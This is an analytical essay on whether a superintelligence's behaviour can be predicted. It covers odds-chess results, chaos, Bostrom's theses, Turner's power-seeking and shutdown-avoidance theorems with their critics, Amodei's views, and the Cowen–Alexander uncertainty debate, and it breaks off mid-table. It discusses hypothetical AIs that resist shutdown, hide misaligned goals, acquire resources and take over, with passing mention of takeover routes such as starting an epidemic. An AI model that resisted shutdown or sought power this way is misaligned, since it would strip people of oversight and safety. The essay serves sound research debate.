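Chess players measure differences in skill with the Elo system. If one player's rating is higher than another's by some gap, the weaker player's expected score per game is

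E = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of 400 points, the weaker player can expect 1/11, or about 9%. A gap of 800 gives 1/101, or about 1%, which might mean two draws and 98 losses in a hundred games. A gap of 1,000 gives about 0.3%.

In January 2025, VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* put the strongest engines above 3,600 and Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, at 2,833. That gap of about 770 points would give Carlsen an expected score of roughly 1%. The figure is rough because human ratings come mainly from games between humans, and engine ratings from games between engines. The rating formula uses only differences, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would greatly change Carlsen's expected score without changing any forecast about engines playing each other. Even so, hardly anyone doubts that the engine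 would win.

### A known goal, and a loser

Yudkowsky himself said that this kind of forecast requires knowing the agent's goal. He could predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knew Kasparov was trying to win. If a friend were driving you and you had no idea where they wanted to go, you could not predict where you would end up, even if you knew they were an excellent driver. So the chess comparison does not answer a sceptic who doubts that we can know a superintelligence's goals. What we can predict about an agent without knowing its goal is a separate question.

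In chess, one player's win is the other's loss, but on the drive to the airport both people in the car get what they want. Even if we were certain that a superintelligence would achieve its goal, humans might not lose anything. A machine whose goal was to prove theorems with a modest supply of electricity could succeed and leave everyone alone. Someone who uses Stockfish as a model of human extinction has already assumed that the machine's goals are incompatible with humanity's, which was the third premise of the argument for catastrophe.

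### Playing without a queen

Chess players start with equal forces, but in a conflict with a superintelligence, people would start with control of the power stations, factories and armies. Odds chess, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, is a closer comparison. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero has versions built for odds chess, and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers.

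Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describe two of the best-known blitz matches, both against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) cover the engine's larger trials against human players. In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

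| Engine starts without | Human side | Human's time | Engine's result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | David Navara | rapid and blitz | lost 3–7 | VnExpress |
| a knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s | lost 3.5–4.5 | VnExpress |
| a knight | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | won 14–2 | Kaufman |
| a rook | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | won 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| a rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 min + 30 s | won 18, drew 8, lost 5 | Leela Chess Zero |
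| its queen, against an opponent without a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | lost 14–20 | Leela Chess Zero |

Great skill can evidently make up for a lot of missing material in chess. An extra rook was once enough for any master to beat any opponent, but Nakamura now loses to a chess engine at blitz even with that advantage. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games in the queen-for-knight challenge at its slower time limit, yet Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in the challenge. In Jerusalem, no human won a game with an accuracy score below 97%, and some lost with scores above 90%.

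Humans do better in slow games. Leela Chess Zero estimates that at classical time limits, a player rated about 2,400 would break even against the engine with an extra rook, and one rated about 2,600 with an extra knight. If the best engines are rated about 3,600, a single knight makes up for a gap of roughly 1,000 points and raises the human's expected score from 0.3% to 50%. This comparison mixes the two pools of ratings, and the engine was playing quickly on a home computer, so the true figure could be quite different. Sceptics can reasonably say that the stronger mind wins only when its disadvantages are not too large, and that the Stockfish example leaves this out because the players start with equal material.

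The time limit mattered almost as much as material. With rook odds, the engine performed at a rating of 2,909 in blitz against some of the world's top 50 players, but at only 2,321 in the long games in Jerusalem. Humans would also want plenty of time against a superintelligence, but they might not get it. Chess players take turns, so the engine has to wait for its opponent however fast it calculates. Outside chess, an AI working at many times human speed could take a hundred actions before a committee had met to discuss the first.

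Simple positions also helped the humans. Benjamin, a 60-year-old former US champion, won his first two games by keeping the pawns locked together, which left the engine little scope for complications. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observed that in odds chess, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension, even if the engine must give up still more material to do so. In a discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played only about 15 normal games described beating the engine after several attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Once few pieces remained, the player could check that none of the engine's possible replies did any harm. People guarding an AI could do something similar if they kept its options few enough to check.

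But companies are doing the opposite when they give AI agents access to email, money, computer networks and laboratories. A grandmaster playing an engine that starts without its queen doesn't give the queen back halfway through the game. A superintelligence might start with almost no resources and acquire them by being useful, so counting only what it has at the start could make people overconfident.

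Leela, however, had the advantage of practice. It lost to Navara while running its ordinary network, and beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, by 9.5 to 4.5 after its developers switched to a network trained for odds chess. By December 2025 the odds versions had played more than a million games. A superintelligence could study an enormous record of human behaviour, but it would have no earlier takeovers to learn from and might not be able to try again if it failed.

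Even in chess, it helps to know the engine's exact objective. Several of the weaker players in Jerusalem got draws because Leela is set to play as if every opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. When an opening went badly, it often allowed an early draw by repetition against someone it would probably have beaten. A spectator who assumed that the engine always played to win would have predicted the wrong result in those games.

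### Where intelligence stops helping

Some things may be unpredictable even to a superintelligence. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos severely limits how good any agent can become at certain skills, however intelligent it is. In a chaotic system, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially. Weather simulations are useful for several days ahead, but beyond about ten days they are less accurate than a guess based on the historical averages for that place.

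In an article on the website of AI Impacts, a research group, Jeffrey Heninger worked out the limit for a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them, and a ball bounces among them without friction. If your prediction of the ball's path is off by a small sideways distance d, the ball hits the disk slightly away from where you predicted, at a point where the surface is turned by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles that angle, so by the time the ball reaches the next disk, your error has grown to at least 2L/R times d, or five times d.

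After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom becomes 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so you can no longer say whether the ball will hit the next disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from setting up the ball much more precisely than to within an atom's width. Better instruments extend the prediction by only a few bounces. A person who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it after three or four bounces, and a machine a million times more precise would manage only eight or nine more.

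Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. Heninger says that professionals catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at ramps that send it back to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. One reader argued in reply to the essay that this is what intelligence is for. We can't forecast the weather a month ahead, but we build houses that keep us dry in most kinds of weather. An agent can steer towards a result without predicting everything on the way, as long as it can keep observing and correcting. A spectator who couldn't predict the ball's next move could still safely bet that a professional would outscore a beginner.

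Chaos still limits an agent that cannot keep making corrections. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely for a long time. One reader objected that people are easy to manipulate and that many humans are already very good at it. Another replied that if chaos forced the superintelligence to keep intervening, a nature retreat might be enough to free someone from its influence.

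Chaos protects us more from plans that need an exact result than from plans that don't. An unforeseeable meeting could ruin a plan to keep a particular politician loyal for twenty years, but a plan to start an epidemic could work without anyone knowing who would infect whom.

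## Predicting an agent whose goals are unknown

We can predict that Stockfish will win at chess because we know that winning is its goal. Nobody knows what goals a superintelligence would have, so even if we were sure it would achieve them, we couldn't tell what would happen to people. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) suggests three ways to predict what such a machine would do. If its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, it would pursue that goal. If engineers built it by copying a human brain, it might keep that person's motives. And if some intermediate steps help with almost any goal, we could expect it to take them whatever its final goal was.

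According to Hubinger, Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, so it is hard to predict what one would do from its designers' intentions. Forecasters also can't base predictions on a copied human brain, because nobody has made one. The warnings therefore depend heavily on the intermediate steps a superintelligence would take toward its goal. If those steps include seizing resources and stopping people from interfering, a person could expect a misaligned superintelligence to be deadly without knowing its goal.

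### Basic drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that giving an AI a harmless goal does not make the AI harmless. He expected any sufficiently advanced system to model its own workings and improve itself. It would turn its goals into a utility function, which scores every outcome by how good it is, and try to act like the rational agent of economics. It would then protect that function from alteration, protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

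That qualification allows for designers who know how to counteract the drives. Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. He observed that hardly anyone has a drive to fill in a tax return, but people with very different ambitions do it because not doing it would cause trouble that gets in the way of any of those ambitions.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. On this view, a superintelligence could care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

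An agent could be very clever and still not see that its goal was pointless. Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at arranging for all his operations to fall on Tuesdays. Even if there are moral truths that motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent could plan superbly and lack what it needs to understand them.

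The thesis is about which minds are possible. It doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely, or that designers could easily install the one they want. On its own, it makes a superintelligence harder to predict, so a sceptic who thinks the future is unknowable could accept it.

The instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to make up for this. Some things are worth having as means, and Bostrom calls them convergent if attaining them would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He named five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. The sand-counter can't count after someone has switched it off, won't count if someone gives it a different goal, and could check its total more often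 with more computers. (Noah Smith's forecast of peaceful coexistence is a rival claim of the same kind, in which cooperation is the step that helps with almost any goal.)

Bostrom gave many exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it. It might also stop needing some of its intelligence, as the sea squirt does. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. An agent with equally powerful rivals, or without cheap technology, might not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources.

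He did not think a modest goal guaranteed modest behaviour, though. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use any spare resources to check the count again and again. Each check would offer a smaller benefit than the last, but never zero, so the AI would stop only if it had something better to do or if checking carried a penalty. A goal with a natural limit is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, although a small penalty for using resources would stop the checking in this example, and a designer could try to build one in.

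Bostrom argued that the thesis lets us expect a superintelligence to pursue convergent means, such as gaining resources and surviving, but not foresee how it would do so, since it might use physics that nobody has discovered. This is another case of Vingean uncertainty, like expecting a stronger chess player to win without being able to predict the moves. He also warned that good behaviour might not last. A machine that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people while cooperation produced more digits, and destroy them as soon as it expected that to produce more.

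### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the vague phrase "a wide range of final goals" with a way of counting goals. They used a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding it for good results. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states. In each state it chooses an action, which determines the next state or the odds of each possible next state. A reward function R gives every state a number, which the agent collects for each step it spends there. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ.

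A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. An optimal policy is one that earns the largest expected total, and V\*(s, γ) stands for that total when the agent starts from state s. Turner and colleagues then define the power of a state as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being where it already is, which it can't control. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals.

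If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can either stay in its current state or move to one other state and stay there, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

The theorem requires a symmetry between the futures that different actions make possible. We can write each future as a list of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less. One set of futures contains a copy of another if swapping the labels on some pairs of states turns every future in the smaller set into one in the larger set.

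"Most" also has a special meaning here. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and those numbers can be rearranged among the states. An action tends to be optimal if, for every reward function, at least as many of the possible rearrangements favour the action as favour the alternative.

Suppose that the futures after action A contain a copy of the futures after action B, and that the agent can reach the states in those futures only by choosing A or B now. Then A tends to be optimal, whatever the discount rate. The proof uses the label swap. If a reward function makes B strictly better than A, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes A strictly better than B. Every rearrangement of the rewards that favours B therefore has a partner that favours A, and no two share the same partner.

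The main theorem concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future. That average depends only on where the agent finally settles, which may be a single state or a cycle of several. If one set of these resting places contains a copy of another, and neither set shares any states with the other resting places that might be best, then settling somewhere in the larger set tends to be optimal. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so such an agent tends to avoid it if it could settle in several other states instead.

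### Shutdown or three rooms

Suppose an agent has two buttons. One shuts it down for good. The other lets it into a hallway, from which it can enter any of three rooms and stay there forever. The agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so only four rewards matter, one for shutdown and one for each room.

If the four rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each reward is equally likely to be the largest. Shutdown is best 1/4 of the time, so avoiding it is optimal for 3/4 of reward functions. With n rooms the fraction is n/(n + 1), which is 90% for nine rooms and 99% for 99 rooms.

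We can get the same answer without any random draw. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 10, 7, 4 and 1 to shutdown and the three rooms. Six of these give the 10 to shutdown, and the other 18 give it to a room. The agent has no fear of death and avoids shutdown only because one of the rooms is usually better. The more rooms there are, the more often that is true.

Seeking power is not quite the same as acting optimally, even in the model. Turner and colleagues give a small example with uniform rewards. One action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Power is an average, so large gains for a few reward functions can outweigh small losses for many.

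Turner and colleagues wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. But they conjectured that optimal agents who care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their theorem doesn't model other agents, and they said they did not yet understand when one agent's power-seeking would disempower others.

### Counting sheep

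Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objected to how states are counted, and replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep, and the agent can move freely among them but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the futures in every room, so by the same theorem going to sleep is optimal for most reward functions. With three rooms and twelve Dreamland states, staying awake is optimal for 3/15 of reward functions, or one in five.

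Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive answers. They can accept that an AI would go to Dreamland, which would give us an easy way to make AI safe. Or they can say that a clever AI would notice that one dream is much like another. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an AI will do, and the argument that an AI would avoid shutdown relies on that number.

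The second answer is surely right, and it weakens the counting argument, because the number of states in a situation depends partly on how finely the modeller divides it. A simpler argument remains, which assumes that the AI has goals concerning the outside world. An AI that wants to cure a disease or build a factory gets nothing from Dreamland, however many dreams it offers. The assumption is plausible, since companies have good commercial reasons to train AI to get things done in the world, but the theorem was supposed to work without assumptions about goals.

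### Goals do not come out of a hat

Thorstad's more important objection is that training doesn't pick goals at random. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If those values were swapped, he would prefer robbery. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime. It would be silly to conclude that he was lucky not to be a criminal, because the way he acquired his values did not make every rearrangement equally likely.

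This seems right, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipated it. They observed that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under their conditions. But we do have other information, they noted, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The 3/4 in the example is not the probability that a real AI will resist shutdown.

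Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains how the counting might still be useful. He defines a "random agent" as one whose utilities come from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no pattern of preferences except complete indifference. The distribution represents our ignorance, and he doesn't claim that real AIs will resemble a random agent. But if agents tend to seek power by default, if high intelligence doesn't remove that tendency, and if alignment is difficult, then before releasing a new system we should not be extremely confident that training has removed it either. He adds that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1%, as Smith did, therefore needs a positive reason to trust the training, not just doubts about the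 theorem.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours so that it could run more trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which replied that it would not do this because the aim was to save lives. He concludes that systems trained on most of human writing understand what we mean far better than the simple programs in the usual examples of misaligned goals. One of those programs had learned to open chests with keys, but when its makers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

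A modern chatbot would not make that mistake, but GPT-4o's answer shows that it could predict what people would object to. By the orthogonality thesis, a system could predict these objections perfectly and still have goals that give them no weight. Thorstad himself accepts that an AI with bad goals might have reason to hide them, in which case asking it would not reveal much.

His argument about the size of the error is stronger. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it would not kill anyone. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to give far too little weight to what happens to people, or value something else so much that achieving it outweighed the harm. Imperfect training does not imply either. The likely size of the errors depends on how training works, which the theorem does not model.

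### Systems that learn

Real AI systems are not optimal either. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, tried to remove that assumption. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as the reward function for a training run, and produces a choice. Suppose each setting that leads the system to choose shutdown can be rearranged in n different ways that lead it to choose something else, and no two of these settings share a rearrangement. Then at least n times as many settings lead away from shutdown as towards it. With the two buttons, n is 3. Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure that meets this condition retargetable. It need not find the best choice, as long as changing the setting in the right way changes what it does.

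Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, explores so badly that it never leaves the first room, whatever reward it gets, so nobody can retarget it to anything outside. A better algorithm might be able to explore the next three rooms. If a key in the first room is worth more than a sword further on, this algorithm may stay where it is, but if we swap the two values, it will fetch the sword. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods are generally more retargetable, because a useful method can teach many different tasks. If they are right, present systems could look harmless partly because they are not yet able to carry out the dangerous options.

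This answers the objection about optimality fairly well, but the objection about randomness remains, because a forecaster still has to turn a count of settings into a probability, and engineers choose their settings on purpose. Turner and Tadepalli also say their results are no cause for concern if the AI is aligned.

Turner has since become more critical of his own work. On his website, TurnTrout, he calls the focus on optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame", though he still likes the theory in the later paper and thinks it might apply to realistic systems. In his 2024 post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he went further, arguing that there was no good evidence that future language models would become an existential risk by themselves "even without being prompted towards a large-scale task". He was more worried about misuse by governments, competitive pressure to automate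 decisions, and people who turn models into agents and give them large projects.

That last worry has become more important since he wrote. His reassurance never covered agents with big jobs to do. Companies now sell agents that work on large projects for hours or days, so the systems it did cover make up a smaller share of those in use.

### From open options to a takeover

An agent can keep its options open without trying to rule the world. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would actually pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe needs the third and strongest claim. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Bostrom infers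 the second claim from the first with the word "implying", but nothing in his definition supports the third.

An agent that avoids shutdown also won't necessarily try to conquer the world. Trying to conquer the world would give an agent a reason to keep itself running, but a system that resisted shutdown so that it could go on saving whales would satisfy the theorem too.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whose paper "Instrumental divergence" both Thorstad and Tarsney discuss, also finds that agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to preserve their options. But he argues that this is only a bias towards certain choices, and that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This would offer little protection against a superintelligence that could create other agents. Gallow's objection to how power is defined is harder to answer. If power means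 the ability to pursue your ends without sacrificing anything, then everyone has a reason to want it, but knowing this doesn't help us predict how anyone will behave.

Tarsney tries to rescue a substantive claim. He says an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (sets of odds over outcomes). If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the choice in every direction, a random agent is certain to choose it and will even take some risk to reach it. Survival comes close to meeting this condition, because a living agent can usually get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. But most real decisions open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent will prefer.

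His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. Suppose there are four. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table shows the best expected utility that two kinds of agent could get.

| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome likelier |
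|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one result it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one result it likes. We can't say which position an agent would choose without knowing which kind it is. This limits forecasting, and the argument comes from someone who thinks the convergence thesis contains some truth.

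The limit matters much less when an agent could gain absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could always get its favourite, so no position would be better for either agent in the table. The hard-to-please agent would prefer such power to both positions. The easy-to-please agent would prefer it to the second but would do just as well in the first, where it can already rule out the one outcome it dislikes. Tarsney expects that near-absolute power would tempt most agents who maximise expected utility, unless they already had good prospects or stood to lose a lot by trying. In a world of many AIs with similar abilities, where nobody could hope for such power and seeking it was dangerous, the thesis would predict rather little. The forecast is therefore strongest in the case that people like Yudkowsky worry about, a single system far ahead of everyone else.

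Even there, it covers only agents who maximise expected utility. Tarsney doubts the usual argument that any sufficiently advanced agent must do so, and notes that an AI might dislike seeking power. One agent's power also doesn't always come at the expense of another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so polite that each would accept whatever the others suggested, which gives every one of them absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive once people want different things and refuse to give way, and a superintelligence with strange goals would presumably be in that situation with us.

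*The Veto Variable* (September 2026) tries to avoid relying on random goals. It treats the human ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, and derives this from assumptions about persistence instead of from a distribution over goals. This answers the objection to drawing goals at random. However, the paper concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". An AI might have some reason to escape human control but much stronger reasons to accept it, just as most employees would prefer not to have a boss but still go to work.

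### Amodei's weaker argument

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked readers to imagine "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", 50 million of them, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thought this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and that the main question was whether it would.

He rejected the answer that AI will do what its makers train it to do, because AI systems have proved unpredictable and hard to control. But he also rejected the claim that they are bound to seek power. In the version he described, which does not depend on counting reward functions, companies train a model on many kinds of tasks, and gaining power helps with many of them. The model might learn to seek power in general, or learn a way of reasoning that leads it to do so, and then treat the real world as one more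 task. This argument is better than the theorem in one respect, because it gives a reason why training in particular would produce the tendency.

Amodei still thought it was "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" mistaken for proof. In his experience, people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat stories about those systems turn out to be wrong. He objected most to the assumption that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's research suggested to him that models learn a wide range of humanlike personalities from the text they are trained on, and that later training mostly selects among these. Later training can also teach a model how to do its work, so it needn't derive its methods from its goals alone.

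The danger he accepted instead comes from the unpredictability of trained systems. He argued that models develop strange behaviour for many reasons. Some of it will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive, which matters more as models become more capable. "We don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens," he wrote, but he gave several possible ones. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel, decide that humanity deserves to die for what it does to animals, or come to believe that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat all the other players. It might also have an unstable or power-hungry personality. He concluded that misalignment was neither inevitable nor even probable from first principles, but that it was a real risk with a "measurable probability".

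Amodei thus agrees with sceptics such as Smith that we can't work out in advance what goals these systems will have, and he counts this as a reason for concern. His concern also rests on misbehaviour that Anthropic had already seen in its own tests, and it doesn't depend on a high failure rate. Suppose one powerful model in a hundred came out of training with lasting destructive tendencies that tests missed. If companies trained fifty powerful models, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

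But the one in a hundred is invented, and a real figure can't be derived from unpredictability alone. A model with an odd personality might do something harmless, such as answering everything in verse. Most of Amodei's examples are models that have some reason to attack people, and these could be a tiny share of the strange ones. The share would be much larger if models with harmless but peculiar aims also found it useful to take power from people, as the instrumental convergence thesis claims. Amodei's argument doesn't require that thesis, but the probability he reaches depends a good deal on whether it is true.

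## Tyler Cowen and his critics: what follows from not knowing

Amodei counts the unpredictability of AI as a reason for concern, but the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was a reason to worry less. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Cowen argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can foresee what AI will do to the world beyond the short term. He concluded that the extinction scenario should not impress people very much, and that they should go ahead with AI.

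### The printing press and the "boom"

Cowen (2023) observed that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring. He credited the press with enabling the scientific and industrial revolutions, but said it also brought the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and perhaps helped cause the religious wars of the seventeenth century. He would still choose to have the press. He thought people had understood just as little about where fire and fossil fuels would lead, and he imagined an early critic of fire objecting that everything would burn.

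Cowen also warned that people who keep arguing about AI may grow steadily more pessimistic without learning anything new, and he called their resulting confidence an "illusion of predictability". Destroying things is easier than creating them, and destruction is also easier to describe. The case for disaster comes down to "boom!", but a story of adaptation has to explain how a great many things fit together. Someone in 1800 who learned that machines would one day do nearly all the farm work could easily have described millions of labourers starving, but hardly anyone could have described the jobs that the labourers' descendants would do instead. Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He appealed to Friedrich Hayek and, more tentatively, to Popper, whose argument about future knowledge supports the same conclusion.

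Cowen expected AI to cause a lot of disruption but to do considerably more good than harm, and he had helped to fund alignment research.

The history of failed predictions gives Cowen some support. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the technological disasters that many people expected to destroy civilisation, which has so far survived. But it also grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs a separate assessment. Governments reduced some kinds of pollution partly because people had warned about them, and a nuclear war could still happen. Such a list also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

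Some people partly foresaw the effects of printing. In the 1480s the archbishop of Mainz, the city where Gutenberg had worked, began censoring printed translations because he feared what ordinary readers would make of them. Although he could not have foreseen Martin Luther, he saw that cheap books threatened the authority of the Church.

Cowen's two conclusions need to be assessed separately, because a person can accept either without the other. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might think that far too high to go ahead with building superintelligence, while someone who puts it at 20% might still go ahead because they expect a more reckless country to build it otherwise.

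### Unlikely futures can add up

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on Astral Codex Ten (MR is Marginal Revolution). He defined the fallacy as arguing that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He said people had reasoned the same way about when powerful AI would arrive, and AI had then moved faster than most of them expected. He put the chance of extinction at 33%, so he thought Cowen would probably be right that things would be fine, and he objected only to the reasoning.

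Cowen called extinction "a distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", though he never wrote that everything would be fine. Any future described in enough detail is a distant possibility, but extinction includes many such futures. Suppose there are 1,000 detailed futures, each with a probability of 0.1%, and humans die out in 200 of them. Each future is a distant possibility, but the chance of extinction is 20%. To get a low probability, Cowen needs some reason to think that few of the possible futures are deadly, and not knowing what will happen doesn't give him one.

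Cowen's warning about long arguments holds up better. Hearing the same case for the hundredth time should not make anyone more confident of it. The warning also applies to reassuring arguments, although these may be harder to make vivid. If people know as little as Cowen thinks, nobody should be very confident of survival either.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees with Cowen about nearly every other technology, denied that his fear depended on a detailed scenario. He thought that minds smarter and faster than ours, able to copy themselves and pursue goals, would take control of the future one way or another, and that most of the results would be terrible for humans. He argued that someone watching the first people use fire could have predicted that humans would dominate other animals without foreseeing anything else about history. Cowen's complaint about long chains of reasoning does not apply to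 this argument, though it still requires claims about goals that remain disputed in the debate over instrumental convergence.

### Inventions and successor species

Alexander said he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three. The first was that the base rate for things killing all of humanity is very low, and the situation is too uncertain to give us the strong evidence we would need to move away from it.

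Some critics do argue like this. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the base rate of human extinction at zero and recommends starting any estimate there, though it admits that the past is a limited guide. A base rate of zero is less informative than it looks, because anyone alive to make a forecast will find that humans have never died out, however dangerous the past was.

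A base rate also requires a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagined an opponent who counts a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, none of which killed everyone. He answered with about a dozen cases in which a species gave rise to a more intelligent one, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*, and said the successor wiped out its predecessor each time. The first class suggests a risk of about 0% and the second about 100%.

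Neither figure should be so extreme. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for small samples. If something has happened k times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The rule assumes that the trials are alike and that every possible frequency was equally likely before the first trial.

| Reference class | Trials | Times the older group died out | Laplace's estimate |
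|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 100 | 0 | 1/102, or about 1% |
| More intelligent successors | 12 | 12 | 13/14, or about 93% |

Someone who is 90% sure that AI belongs with the inventions, and gives the other class 10%, gets an overall risk of about 10%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the class they think AI probably doesn't belong to.

The successor species are a weak reference class, though. Fossils from Kenya suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same region for hundreds of thousands of years, and many people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA. A species can also disappear by slowly evolving into another one, without being killed off. Alexander used the example to show that both sides can pick a class that suits their conclusion, which people on the forum LessWrong call "reference class tennis". He didn't claim that his class settled the argument. Choosing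 between the classes means deciding whether a superintelligence would be more like a printing press, which does nothing until somebody uses it, or more like another species with its own aims, and using a base rate was supposed to avoid that question.

### The alien starship

In Alexander's second reconstruction, extinction has a 1% chance because it is only one of perhaps a hundred ways the future could go. To show what is wrong with this, he imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might be scientists or missionaries. They might want to buy uranium, prefer to settle on Venus, or have died long ago. They might also kill everyone. By this reasoning, if the list has a hundred entries, the chance that they will kill everyone is 1%, and adding another hundred harmless possibilities would halve it.

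The same trick works in the other direction. We could list four separate outcomes in which the aliens kill us (for our water, for religious reasons, to remove a future rival, or by accident with their engine exhaust) and count all peaceful visits as one.

| How we divide the outcomes | Deadly entries | Harmless entries | Chance of death if all entries are equally likely |
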